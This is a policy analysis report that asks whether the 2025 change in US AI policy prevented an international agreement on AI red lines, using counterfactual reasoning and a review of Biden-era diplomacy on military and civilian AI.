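# Did the 2025 change in US policy prevent an international agreement on AI red lines?

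## The agreement that was not reached and how to test explanations for it

In September 2025 a coalition of scientists, former heads of state and civil society groups asked the world's governments to agree, before the end of 2026, on limits that artificial intelligence must never cross, known as red lines. By early December 2026 governments had concluded no binding international agreement that set any. One obvious possible explanation is a change in policy in the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies. From January 2025 the new administration of Donald Trump moved away from the AI policy of his predecessor, Joe Biden, and towards open rejection of global AI governance. This change, the 2025 policy turn, began before the appeal. But rivalry between the major powers and the money at stake in AI may already have put an agreement out of reach. Choosing between these explanations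 requires judging what would have happened without the policy turn, which nobody can observe, so the first step is to define the agreement that was not reached.

### What the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked for

Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines on 22 September 2025, at the United Nations' eightieth-anniversary meeting. Three groups organised it: the French Center for AI Safety, a Paris non-profit; The Future Society, which advises governments on AI; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Their press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), lists more than 200 individuals and 70 organisations among the first signatories. The individuals included nine former heads of state or ministers, such as Mary Robinson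 of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, and ten Nobel laureates, such as the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The Global Call's website now lists more than 300 individuals and more than 90 organisations.

Staff of the companies that such limits would constrain also signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. Other signatories included Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the Chinese AI developer Z.ai. No government signed. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* predicted an "uphill battle" in turning the words into action. One reason is that none of the signatories had the authority to commit a state.

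The signatories urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, which was fifteen months away, and to make those lines "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

The campaign's organisers list examples of red lines on their website but decline to endorse any of them. Some would limit how people use AI, by barring states from giving an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons and barring everyone from using AI for mass surveillance. Others would limit how AI systems behave, by barring developers from deploying AI that can copy itself without human authorisation or developing AI that its operators cannot shut down. Gizmodo, a technology news site, mocked the campaign for leaving the hard part to governments. Most appeals of this sort do the same, but the vagueness makes the outcome harder to explain. A government that would never give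 up autonomous weapons might readily ban AI-generated images of child abuse, so any claim that red lines were impossible, or that they were within reach, needs to specify which ones.

It is also somewhat unclear whether the signatories wanted a legally binding agreement. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes the Call as a request for an "international political agreement", while Fast Company (2025) reported that the campaigners wanted "binding" red lines. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, as people signed it, uses neither word and refers only to "an international agreement". The press release suggests that the campaigners wanted binding rules, because it warns of a world "without binding international rules". The demand for enforcement suggests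 the same, since governments seldom build enforcement machinery around a voluntary promise. The word "political" in the OECD post was probably not meant to exclude law, because the post goes on to suggest a framework convention, which is a treaty that sets general duties and leaves the detail to later agreements.

Still, the choice of word determines what counts as failure. A declaration at a 2026 summit would have satisfied the signatories if they wanted a political agreement, but no declaration would have been enough if they wanted a binding one. In the first case, the question is why leaders would not go even as far as a declaration.

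The organisers' own timetable was more modest than either reading suggests. They wrote that by the end of 2026, states might start a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing ministers might launch negotiations for a binding treaty. By that standard, the Call could have succeeded in December 2026 before any treaty text existed. The timetable also relied on the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance to help define the red lines in July 2026, but the Dialogue could offer only weak support. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) explains that it is a non-negotiating forum where governments, companies and scientists exchange practices and do not draft treaties. When it met in Geneva, Secretary-General António Guterres was still describing what any future agreement would have to look like, according to *From AI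 to 'killer robots'* (Johnson), and the next session was not until May 2027. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that a gathering of Nobel laureates and other experts in Rome that same July called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI in nuclear weapons operations, which suggests that no such treaty existed yet.

### Terms, and four meanings of failure

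In this report, a red line is a limit on what AI systems may do, or on what people may use them for, that its authors intend to hold without exception. A binding agreement, which most people would call a treaty, creates obligations under international law for the states that consent to it. A state usually signs a treaty first and then consents to it by formally ratifying it, often after a domestic vote. In the United States, the president may ratify a treaty only after two-thirds of the senators present have approved it. Once enough states have ratified the treaty, it enters into force for those states. This can take years. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the organisers cite as a precedent, opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975.

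There is already one binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. It obliges its parties to keep AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it contains no list of prohibitions of the kind the Call's organisers wanted. They treat it as something to build on.

A political declaration is a public statement of principles that governments endorse without taking on legal obligations. A president can join one without ratification, and a successor can drop it just as easily. The American and Chinese presidents made this kind of political commitment in 2024 when they agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

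The last term is the consensus rule, under which a decision fails if any one state objects. It governs the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties meet in Geneva and have for years discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. The parties' conference of November 2026 fell just before the Call's deadline. An objection from either the United States or Russia is enough to stop a text. If two governments object, the text fails even if one of them withdraws its objection, so it is hard to attribute the failure to either.

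Why spend so long on what failure means? The political scientist James Fearon gives the reason. In *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (1991) he observes that scholars often set out to explain a single event, such as the failure of the United States to act as the leading power between the world wars, as though the event were a variable. It becomes the value of a variable only when the scholar says what might have happened instead. For AI red lines there are at least four candidates:

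1. A treaty on red lines in force by the end of 2026.
2. Formal negotiations for such a treaty opened by then.
3. A political declaration on red lines by then, with the United States among its signatories.
4. A treaty at some later date.

For a treaty to be in force by December 2026, states would have had to propose, draft, sign and ratify it in fifteen months, which would have been hard even for a willing group of allies. The organisers were aiming to open negotiations, which a coalition could in principle have done without the United States. An American president's attitude matters most for the declaration, because it needs no Senate vote. Nobody can yet say that the later treaty has failed, so the most anyone can claim is that the policy change delayed it or made it less likely. Proving that no treaty could have been in force by December 2026 would therefore establish very little about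 the declaration.

### The two explanations

According to the policy-turn explanation, the US government was best placed to bring other governments to an agreement, but in 2025 it stopped trying and began to object. On this explanation, governments would probably have reached at least one of the outcomes that the Call's signatories could have counted as success if Biden's policy had continued.

According to the structural explanation, the major powers each expected too much military and commercial gain from AI to accept firm limits on it, whoever governed in Washington. On this view, the 2025 change in US policy made an existing refusal more explicit, and perhaps made it come earlier, but did not change the outcome.

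Here, a "structural" cause is a lasting condition, such as rivalry or economic incentive, that affects whichever government is in office. A cause is decisive if the outcome would probably have been different without it. The 2025 change in US policy could therefore have considerably reduced the chances of an agreement without being decisive.

### How to test a claim about what would have happened

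People who explain events routinely speculate about what would have happened under different conditions, usually without saying so. For example, the political scientist Jack Levy notes the common claim that the United States would not have started the 2003 Iraq War if Al Gore had been president instead of George W. Bush. The policy-turn explanation has the same form, because it implies that the result would have been different under a different administration. Some historians object to this kind of reasoning. Fearon cites A. J. P. Taylor's view that a historian should never speculate about what did not happen.

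Fearon argues that an analyst explaining a single event has to add other cases, because estimating what a cause contributed requires more cases than causes. The usual measure is degrees of freedom, the number of cases minus the number of explanatory variables minus one, and no inference is legitimate when it is below zero. One missing agreement and two suspected causes give minus two. The added cases can be real, such as earlier treaties that states negotiated with or without American leadership, or the analyst can imagine the same world without the policy change. Real cases have known outcomes but differ from the AI case in many ways at once, and any of those differences may explain a different outcome. The imagined case differs in only one respect, but nobody can observe its outcome, so its credibility depends on known facts about the period and on general principles that have support elsewhere.

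Five years later, Tetlock and Belkin (1996) proposed six criteria for judging such arguments in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*. Virmajoki (2020) discusses each of them in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*. The analyst should state the cause and the outcome clearly. The principles that link the two should be compatible with each other and with the imagined change, which should disturb as few established facts as possible. These principles should also fit what theory and statistics already support, and have implications that can be checked against other events. The last criterion offers a way to test the structural explanation. If that explanation rests on the principle that rivals do not accept limits on technologies they value for war, the principle should also hold for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. If it does not, its defenders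 have to explain what makes AI different.

The rule of changing as little as possible is partly a matter of convenience, since small changes are easier to assess. Fearon expects the method to work better for specific policy decisions than for large forces such as nationalism, because a historian can often imagine a leader choosing differently while other influences stay the same. Virmajoki accepts the rule as useful but denies that it is universal, because a factor helps to explain an outcome if changing it would have altered that outcome, even when the change is far-fetched and hard to assess. So the fact that a different AI policy is easier to imagine than great powers without their rivalry is not evidence that the policy mattered more.

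Even a small imagined change to history can require other changes. Fearon illustrates this with a dispute about the First World War. Stephen Van Evera had argued that European leaders' belief in the advantage of striking first made the war far more likely, and that with defensive doctrines the crisis of July 1914 would probably have stayed local. Scott Sagan replied that states with purely defensive armies could not have protected their allies by threatening to attack, which might have invited other wars. Removing the belief in the offensive would therefore have changed other facts about 1914 too. The imagined change must be compatible with all the other facts that the argument relies on, a requirement that Fearon, following the philosopher Nelson Goodman, calls cotenability.

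An argument about American policy must also include the steps between cause and outcome. The closest parallel in Fearon's article is the Brazilian coup of 1964. Alfred Stepan attributed the coup to choices by President João Goulart, who courted the left with sweeping reforms and then treated naval mutineers leniently, which turned senior officers against him. Stepan suggested that other choices might have saved the regime. Fearon finds the account careful but incomplete, because Stepan does not say how events would have gone had Goulart stayed with his divided coalition. If no civilian president could have governed Brazil through the political stalemate, the stalemate explains more of the coup than Goulart's choices do. It is similarly incomplete to argue only that a Biden-style government would have been friendlier to international rules. The argument must also show that Washington would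 have proposed or supported a text, that China and Russia would have found it acceptable, that diplomats would have finished it and, for a treaty, that the Senate would have approved it.

Another cause might have been enough to prevent an agreement. The absence of war between major powers since 1945 is, like the missing AI agreement, a non-event, and many people credit nuclear weapons for it. John Mueller argued that the memory of the Second World War, the superpowers' contentment with the status quo, the character of Soviet ideology and the fear of another conventional war would have kept the peace anyway. In his view, the bomb may have added some restraint, but its effect was redundant. The structural explanation applies the same reasoning to the change in US policy, holding that the rivals' refusal would have blocked an agreement anyway. This argument is strong, but people who use it tend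 to overlook that it also applies to the rivals' refusal. If American refusal and the rivals' refusal were each enough to block an agreement, removing only the rivals' refusal would not have produced one either, so neither cause passes the test of decisiveness.

Fearon points out that ranking two causes requires imagining two worlds, each with only one of the causes. Here, one world would have the rivalry without the US policy change, and the other would have the policy change without the rivalry. Fearon notes that Mueller never explored the second world in his own case. That world is hard to imagine for AI too, because American officials gave competition with China as one reason for changing policy, so without the rivalry the policy might not have changed. A judgement on whether the policy change was decisive can therefore be firmer than one on which cause mattered more.

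### The continuity scenario

The most important counterfactual for this question is the continuity scenario, in which Biden-era AI policy continued after 20 January 2025 and everything else began unchanged. The governments in Beijing and Moscow, the US senators, and the AI companies' plans and funding are all the same at the start. The scenario also assumes that the Call appears in September 2025 with the same deadline, although different US policy might well have prompted a different appeal. Other events after the starting date may respond to US policy, and the purpose of the scenario is to trace those responses.

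What would have happened if the earlier US policy had continued depends on why it continued. Virmajoki illustrates this with the oatmeal he had for breakfast. If there had been no oatmeal because he skipped the shopping, there would probably have been no bread either, but if his children had eaten all the oatmeal, he would have had bread. Similarly, if a Democrat had won the 2024 election, US policy on tariffs, alliances and the war in Ukraine would also have been different, and any of these differences might have altered what China or Russia was willing to sign. Virmajoki recommends choosing a way of changing the cause that does not affect the outcome by another route. The continuity scenario therefore changes only AI policy at the start.

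This gives it a slightly artificial White House that keeps Biden's AI policy alongside Trump's trade policy. Fearon argues that whether a cause could have been absent has no direct bearing on what it caused, so it is not enough to object that no such administration could have existed. A critic has to show that changing AI policy would have forced some further change that also affected the chances of an agreement. That may be possible in places, for instance if other governments' trust in Washington on AI depended on its conduct in trade. A conclusion that depends on such a link deserves less confidence.

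The scenario assumes that Biden's policy continued, not that the United States led the world towards a treaty or was more willing to accept binding limits than Biden's officials had been.

People sometimes make the weaker claim that the change in US policy hastened the failure to reach an agreement, rather than that it prevented one. An agreement that was never reached has no date to bring forward, so this claim makes sense only if it refers to something more specific. It can mean that talks under way collapsed sooner than they otherwise would have, or that governments that would eventually have refused did so openly at an earlier date. Both versions can be tested against evidence because they concern dated events, and both can be true even if the structural explanation is right about the outcome. An early, open refusal may also do harm of its own, because other governments may stop preparing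 for talks they no longer expect.

### An illustration with invented numbers

The calculation below shows why the four outcomes need separate treatment. Its numbers are made up to illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates. Each column multiplies the chances of the steps an agreement would have had to pass. The treaty in this example is one that both the United States and its rivals join.

| Step | Treaty, continuity | Treaty, after the turn | Declaration, continuity | Declaration, after the turn |
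|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington seeks it | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Rivals accept | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Diplomats finish a text in time | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The United States ratifies | 0.3 | 0.3 | not needed | not needed |
| Result | 0.18% | 0.012% | 12% | 2% |

The turn in US policy cuts the chance of a treaty by a factor of fifteen, from about 18 in 10,000 under continuity to about 1 in 10,000. To explain why no treaty existed in December 2026, these absolute chances are a better guide than the ratio, because the chance of having no treaty was above 99.8% either way. Even if Washington had been certain to seek the treaty, with a probability of 1 instead of 0.3, the chance of a treaty would have risen only to 0.6%.

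For the declaration, the change in US policy lowers the chance of agreement from 12% to 2%. The ratio is smaller, at sixfold, but a loss of ten percentage points matters. The change is still not decisive, because the declaration fails 88% of the time even under continuity. If a declaration without China and Russia would have counted, the second step drops out and the chances become 30% under continuity and 5% with the change.

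Each number in a column is conditional on the steps above it. The 0.1 for the rivals is the chance that they accept a treaty if the United States seeks one, and the 0.3 for ratification is the chance that the United States ratifies a finished text that its rivals have already accepted. The condition matters most for the rivals, because a government that expects the United States to block a ban risks nothing by praising it. Such praise is weak evidence of what that government would do if the United States agreed.

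The table also assumes that the policy turn did not change the rivals' willingness to accept an agreement, which may be wrong. If American restraint would have made restraint more attractive to China and Russia, the turn reduced willingness abroad as well as in Washington, and the second line of the table should differ between the columns. If continuity would have tripled the rivals' willingness to accept a treaty, from 0.1 to 0.3, and doubled it for a declaration, from 0.4 to 0.8, the treaty's chance under continuity rises to 0.54%. That is forty-five times the figure after the turn but still about one in two hundred. The declaration's chance rises to 24%, against 2% after the turn. The effect on rivals could therefore matter a good deal for a declaration, but for a treaty it would matter much only alongside large changes in the other steps.

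Readers should question the inputs, because a long enough chain of guesses will make almost anything look improbable, particularly when the guesser forgets that success at one step tends to make the next one easier. But a defender of the policy-turn explanation has to argue that the declaration was likely if US policy had not changed, and even odds just above one half require something like a 0.9 chance that the United States pushes for it, 0.8 that its rivals go along and 0.7 that the text is ready in time. Because the product can never exceed its smallest factor, a treaty that Biden's officials had only a 0.3 chance of seeking could have had at most a 0.3 chance of existing, however cooperative everyone else was. The first question is therefore what those officials wanted.

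## What the Biden administration sought on military and civilian AI

Biden administration officials wrote a declaration on military AI and persuaded dozens of governments to endorse it. Over the same years, they repeatedly explained why they did not want to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. On civilian AI, they imposed some legal duties on American companies and mostly asked foreign governments for promises. They do not seem to have proposed a binding international ban in either field on anything that existing law allowed.

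### The Political Declaration on military AI

On 16 February 2023 Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a summit on military AI in The Hague. She said it could be "a focal point for international cooperation", according to TribLive, an American news site. The US government had not yet announced any endorsing states at the end of October, when the American Journal of International Law published a note on the declaration, *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023).

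On 1 November Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed a revised text. By 13 November, when the State Department formally released it, 45 countries had joined, as Wang reported in the South China Morning Post. The count had reached 54 by March 2024, according to *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), a note by the law firm Akin Gump on the endorsing states' first meeting.

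The revised text, which the online archive AGORA lists among its AI laws and policies as *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), contains ten measures. States that endorse it undertake to have their armed forces adopt the principles, to ensure through steps such as legal reviews that they use military AI lawfully, and to have senior officials oversee high-consequence applications. They should train the people who use the systems, give each system a well-defined purpose, test it throughout its life and make sure that their own defence staff can audit it. They should also take appropriate care, reduce unintended bias and build in safeguards against failure, such as the ability to switch off a malfunctioning system. The measures cover every military use of AI, from weapons to payroll, but none of them prohibits a specific weapon or forbids states to delegate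 a specific decision to a machine.

Steene and Jenks (2023) go through the Declaration paragraph by paragraph in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Shawn Steene worked on the Declaration as a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons. They write that it neither changes the endorsing states' legal obligations nor adds any. They explain that the drafters wrote "minimize" unintended bias because nobody could eliminate it, and that how strict an "appropriate" safeguard must be depends on how bad a failure would be. They also quote a US fact sheet that lists preserving states' "ability to responsibly develop and use AI in the military domain" among the Declaration's goals. Jenkins had used the phrase "responsible speed" for the same idea in The Hague.

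So a government could endorse the Declaration without giving up any weapon it planned to build, although it might have to test that weapon more carefully. Endorsing states promised to publicise their commitment and release "appropriate information" about how they were carrying it out. There are no inspections, and a state that ignores the measures risks only damage to its reputation.

Several major military powers did not join the Declaration. Wang noted China's absence, and the list that the U.S. State Department (2023) published that November does not include Russia, India or Israel. China's absence is the more interesting because it had endorsed a "call to action" on responsible military AI at The Hague. According to the American Journal of International Law note, 57 government representatives there agreed to that text. The Dutch and South Korean hosts had not invited Russia, and India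 and Israel did not endorse it. China may have accepted the call to action but not the Declaration because the call to action was vaguer or because it did not come from Washington.

### The sentence on nuclear weapons

The version that Jenkins launched in February had twelve points, one of which came close to being a red line. It said that states should "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* described this as a central proposal of the text. The document was non-binding and said only that states "should" do this, but the point covered "all" critical actions and did not limit human control to what was appropriate in the circumstances.

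By November it had gone. The word "nuclear" does not appear anywhere in the final text.

Most of the other changes from the same months that can be compared also loosened the text. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces some of the February wording. The February version said states should design military AI so that operators could disengage or deactivate a system that behaved in unintended ways. The November version made this ability one example of an appropriate safeguard. The February version also called for talks on how to apply the practices to exports of military AI. The November version dropped the mention of exports but kept a general promise of further talks, which it moved from the list of measures to the closing commitments. That move and the removal of the nuclear point shortened the list from twelve points to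 ten.

It is unclear why the nuclear sentence was dropped, and Steene and Jenks do not mention the omission. One possible reason is that most of the states Washington was courting have no nuclear weapons, and some, such as Austria, reject any use of them as illegitimate. A sentence about how to take "sovereign decisions" to use them could have put these states off. Another possible reason is that the administration thought the nuclear powers should settle the matter among themselves. *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails*, an article on the November launch republished by the Washington defence think tank CNAS, mentions that the United States had also asked other nations to agree that humans remain in control of nuclear weapons. The statement Biden and President Xi Jinping made on the subject a year later fits the second explanation.

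On either reading, the administration did not abandon the principle. But it got dozens of endorsements for a text without the limit, and got China to accept the limit only in a statement between two leaders. One deleted sentence is weak evidence for a broader conclusion. Still, the 2025 campaigners wanted many governments to agree on firm limits together, and the Declaration, which lost its firmest limit during drafting, is the closest the administration came to trying this.

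### The position on autonomous weapons in Geneva

The administration already opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons more than a year before it launched the Declaration. In early December 2021, US official Josh Dorosin told diplomats in Geneva, who were preparing for the CCW's review conference, that the best way forward was "a non-binding code of conduct", according to AFP's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021). The conference ended on 17 December, having agreed only to hold ten more days of expert talks in 2022. Klare (2022), in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*, writes that Russia and other opponents had stopped the expert group from submitting a report, and that Russia and the United States in particular had used the consensus rule to hold up any binding restriction. Jeremy Kahn (2021), in *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to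 stop killer robots*, also lists the United Kingdom, India and Israel as opponents of binding limits. The US representative called the outcome "a dream mandate" because it ruled nothing out.

Like the United States, France and Germany had sought something less binding than a treaty. They had proposed a political declaration in the same talks, as the Congressional Research Service (2021), which advises members of Congress, noted that month. Some governments may have seen such a declaration as a step towards binding law. The American proposals that followed left that possibility open without committing anyone to it.

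The first came in March 2022, when Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States (2022), in *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies*, proposed a text under which CCW parties "intend to" implement a set of principles "as appropriate", which is the language of a political commitment. That October, the United States joined some 70 countries in a statement at the UN General Assembly that included a reference to an urgent need for "appropriate rules and measures, such as principles, good practices, limitations and constraints", as quoted by AFCEA, an American association for military communications and intelligence. Both supporters and opponents of a treaty could sign a statement with that wording.

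In 2023 the six governments reworked their principles as *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems*, and Poland joined them. The expert group adopted neither the articles nor the rival proposals. The sponsors tried again in 2024, joined by Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*).

The draft articles prohibit states from designing autonomous weapons to target civilians or spread terror among them. They also prohibit designing such weapons if their attacks would invariably cause excessive civilian harm, or if no commander or operator would be responsible for the attacks. These limits have no exceptions, so they are red lines in the sense that the 2025 campaigners used. The sponsors could offer them because international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already sets the same limits. A weapon built to massacre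 civilians is illegal whether or not it is autonomous, and no government claims a right to one. The articles would therefore not have denied the US military any weapon it believed it could lawfully have, though there is some value in telling designers what the existing rules require before a weapon is used.

#### The administration's reasons

The State Department gave its fullest early explanation in March 2023, in written answers to the news site Breaking Defense. Thirty-three Latin American and Caribbean countries had just called for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument, and the department said it was "not the right time". It wrote that states in the expert group still disagreed about which weapons they were discussing and what the problem was, and that it would not be responsible to open talks with "such fundamental divergences in our understandings and purposes". It preferred to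 clarify what existing law requires rather than "begin a negotiation that is likely to fail".

That objection is about timing, so in principle it could stop applying. The department even presented its own proposal to supporters of a treaty as an intermediate step, calling it "the very work that would be necessary to responsibly develop a legally binding instrument". This gives some support to the view that a continuing Biden-style government would eventually have negotiated.

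By 2024 the United States' written objections went further. It sent sixteen pages to the UN Secretary-General, who had asked governments for their views under a General Assembly resolution that the United States had voted for. Its position on timing was unchanged: "we do not believe the time is right for such an endeavor". It argued that the expert group should first work out how the existing rules apply, and then see whether any legal gaps remained. This process can go on for a long time, because a government that doubts there are gaps can always ask for more clarification first.

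The rest of the submission, however, consists largely of arguments that would hold whatever the date:

- Existing law already provides a framework of prohibitions and regulations for these weapons, so a new treaty might add nothing.
- Autonomous weapons are not new. Ships have for decades carried defensive systems such as the Phalanx gun, which can hit incoming missiles faster than a human gunner could.
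- A ban could cost civilian lives by holding back precise "smart" weapons and leaving armies with less discriminating "dumb" ones.
- It is "premature" to conclude that autonomous weapons make escalation more likely, and they might instead buy time for calmer decisions, for example by stopping an attack before anyone has to retaliate.

On this last point the United States wrote that it had "not been persuaded" that security concerns called for new arms control measures.

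In the submission, the United States also rejected "meaningful human control", the standard that many campaigners want in a treaty. It argued that a person who presses a button by reflex whenever a machine recommends a strike has control over the weapon but exercises hardly any judgment. The Pentagon's rule, issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States explained that the right level varies with the weapon and the setting, and that less human involvement is sometimes better. Under the same rule, senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. These approvals make the weapons harder to build, but the rule doesn't forbid any class of them.

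I would not dismiss the argument about judgment, since a treaty that required a person to trigger every attack could well produce the reflexive approval that the Americans described. The argument about civilian lives rests on a less certain assumption, that armies would use better aim to spare civilians and not simply to strike more often. Neither argument would lapse with time. Agreement on definitions would not have been enough, because the administration also believed that a ban would harm civilians. It would have had to change its mind, and the record up to 2024 contains no sign that it was about to.

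#### Keeping the talks where anyone could block them

In its submission, the United States was firmest about where states should negotiate. It said it was "strongly opposed" to parallel efforts that would undermine the expert group, which it valued because all interested states took part and decided by consensus. It warned that efforts elsewhere could lead to "fragmentation and divergent approaches".

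This worry is reasonable, because a treaty without the main military powers would leave most of the world's autonomous weapons outside it. Keeping the talks in the CCW was also convenient for Washington, because any binding text would need Russia's and India's consent and the US would keep its own veto. The Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* reports that the Secretary-General received 58 submissions and that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 47 states in support of some form of prohibition or regulation. A majority like that matters in the General Assembly, but in the CCW a single state's objection can block a text.

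In November 2023 the CCW parties agreed on a stronger mandate for the group, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The United States welcomed it and predicted "a significant deliverable" by the end of the mandate. The phrase "without prejudging its nature" made the mandate acceptable to all parties because it left open whether the instrument would be a treaty.

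### Was a declaration worth having?

The Declaration drew criticism on the day it appeared. In the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023), Michael Klare, a senior fellow at the Washington non-profit, called the principles commendable but pointed out that any state, including the United States, could endorse them and then "violate them with impunity". His colleague Shannon Bugos saw the Declaration as partly a response to demands for a treaty in Geneva, where a significant number of states wanted a ban and the militarily advanced ones were resisting it.

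Stop Killer Robots was harsher. Its response, *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023), ranks the commitments "among the weakest of proposals made by any State" in the UN discussions. It also accuses Washington of going backwards. In the 2022 proposal, the six governments had accepted that states must prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others, but the Declaration did neither.

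This is correct as a comparison of the two texts but less convincing as an account of American policy. The United States did not withdraw the earlier proposal, and it submitted the draft articles, with their prohibitions, a few months later. The State Department had told Breaking Defense that the two efforts were complementary, with one covering weapons and the law of war and the other covering military AI in general. The fairer criticism is that the administration put the prohibitions in the forum where Russia could block them and left them out of the text it could get adopted on its own.

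Klare's point about impunity is strong, but states also violate treaties, often without punishment. Still, a state that breaks a treaty violates international law, and other states can hold it legally responsible, which they cannot do when a state breaks the promise it made in a declaration.

Defenders answered that the Declaration was achievable. Lauren Kahn, a researcher on military technology then at the Council on Foreign Relations, called it a "building block" for international coordination when it appeared, DefenseScoop reported. In comments for the article on the CNAS site in November, by which time she was at Georgetown University, she said that it could offer a practical path towards binding agreement and that its provisions were "common sense agreements that everyone would agree to". The general argument for declarations is that states can join them quickly and that they can attract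 governments that would refuse a treaty. Once those governments' armed forces are used to the practices, a binding version would require less change.

The figures support the claim about speed. The number of endorsing states went from none to 54 in about five months, and the whole effort took thirteen months from its launch. By then, the CCW had been discussing autonomous weapons for almost ten years.

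The Declaration drew in only some of the reluctant states. The United States and the United Kingdom, whose armed forces are among the most advanced, opposed a treaty but accepted the Declaration. Russia, India and Israel, which had opposed binding limits in 2021, were missing from the State Department's list of endorsing states, and so was China. Austria, one of the leading advocates of a treaty, joined and agreed to help chair the endorsing states' working groups. The Declaration therefore brought the United States together with its allies and some governments that wanted much more, but it did not bring in the rivals whose consent a wider agreement would need.

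The administration left office ten months after the number of endorsing states reached 54, too soon to show whether the Declaration would lead to a binding agreement.

### Civilian AI

On civilian AI, the administration first secured voluntary commitments on safety and security from leading developers in July 2023. Congress had failed to pass comprehensive AI legislation, so the White House then used existing presidential powers.

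The main result was the executive order that Biden signed in October 2023. An executive order needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can revoke it. Brookings, a Washington think tank, described the order in an analysis published before the 2024 election. Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry, to make developers of advanced AI systems share their safety test results with the government. The order also provided for cloud computing companies to check who their customers were, and it set standards for how federal agencies use AI.

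The order's reporting duties were legally binding, and Brookings counted them among the only binding transparency rules for the companies concerned. However, they required only disclosure. A developer whose model did badly in a safety test had to tell the government, but the order did not bar the developer from releasing the model. The order prohibited no type of AI model, and it bound only companies within American jurisdiction and the government's own agencies.

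Two days after Biden signed his executive order on AI, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first global summit on AI safety. Harris led the American delegation. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that the most capable AI models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. They also agreed to work together on understanding the risks. The declaration prohibited nothing and was not binding, but it matters to the question of red lines because the United States and China endorsed the same description of the danger. The two countries went on to hold talks on AI in 2024. Harris also argued against focusing too narrowly on human extinction, saying that harms to people's rights and well-being "also feel existential" to those who suffer them. The administration's agenda was therefore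 broader than catastrophic risk, and a list of red lines would have covered only part of it.

In March 2024 the United States led the General Assembly to its first resolution devoted to AI, which had more than 120 co-sponsors and was adopted without a vote. Most of the text concerns safe and trustworthy AI for economic development, and it excludes military uses. One paragraph resembles a prohibition, calling on states to refrain from using AI systems that are impossible to operate in compliance with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. The resolution is only a recommendation, so this paragraph is not binding. As with the draft articles in Geneva, the administration was willing to rule out AI that could not be used lawfully, but it did not seek to change what the law required.

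The network of AI safety institutes was the most technical of these efforts. The United States and the United Kingdom had each set up a government institute to test advanced models, and they signed a partnership agreement in 2024. At the Seoul summit that May, governments promised to work on thresholds for severe risks, and a group of them declared that they intended to link such institutes. The United States hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The nine other founding members included the European Union, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. The institutes planned to share research and develop common ways of testing models. They had no power over each other or over any government, and the network did not set any prohibitions.

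The institutes' work mattered even though it was not law. Any agreement that forbids AI systems from having a certain dangerous ability needs a reliable way to test for it, and the institutes were developing one. But a government can want common tests for many reasons, including to help its companies sell abroad, and wanting them does not commit it to banning systems that fail them.

### The administration's preferred form of agreement

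Abroad, the Biden administration favoured texts that governments could endorse without changing their laws, and these contained more good practices than limits. The firm prohibitions it accepted restated existing law. It imposed binding rules mainly at home, through the 2023 order and an October 2024 national security memorandum on how its own agencies used AI. The main exception was the Council of Europe's convention, a binding treaty that it signed in September 2024.

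This preference has two possible explanations, with different implications for the continuity scenario. Biden's officials may have wanted binding rules but expected the Senate to reject them, so they took what a president could deliver alone. Or they may have believed what they wrote, and thought that new prohibitions on military AI were unnecessary and possibly harmful. The second explanation has much better support for autonomous weapons, because officials gave detailed and consistent written reasons from 2021 to 2024 and did not mention the Senate in them. The evidence is thinner for civilian AI. The administration never had to respond to a serious treaty proposal on a topic such as self-replicating systems, so nobody knows what it would have argued.

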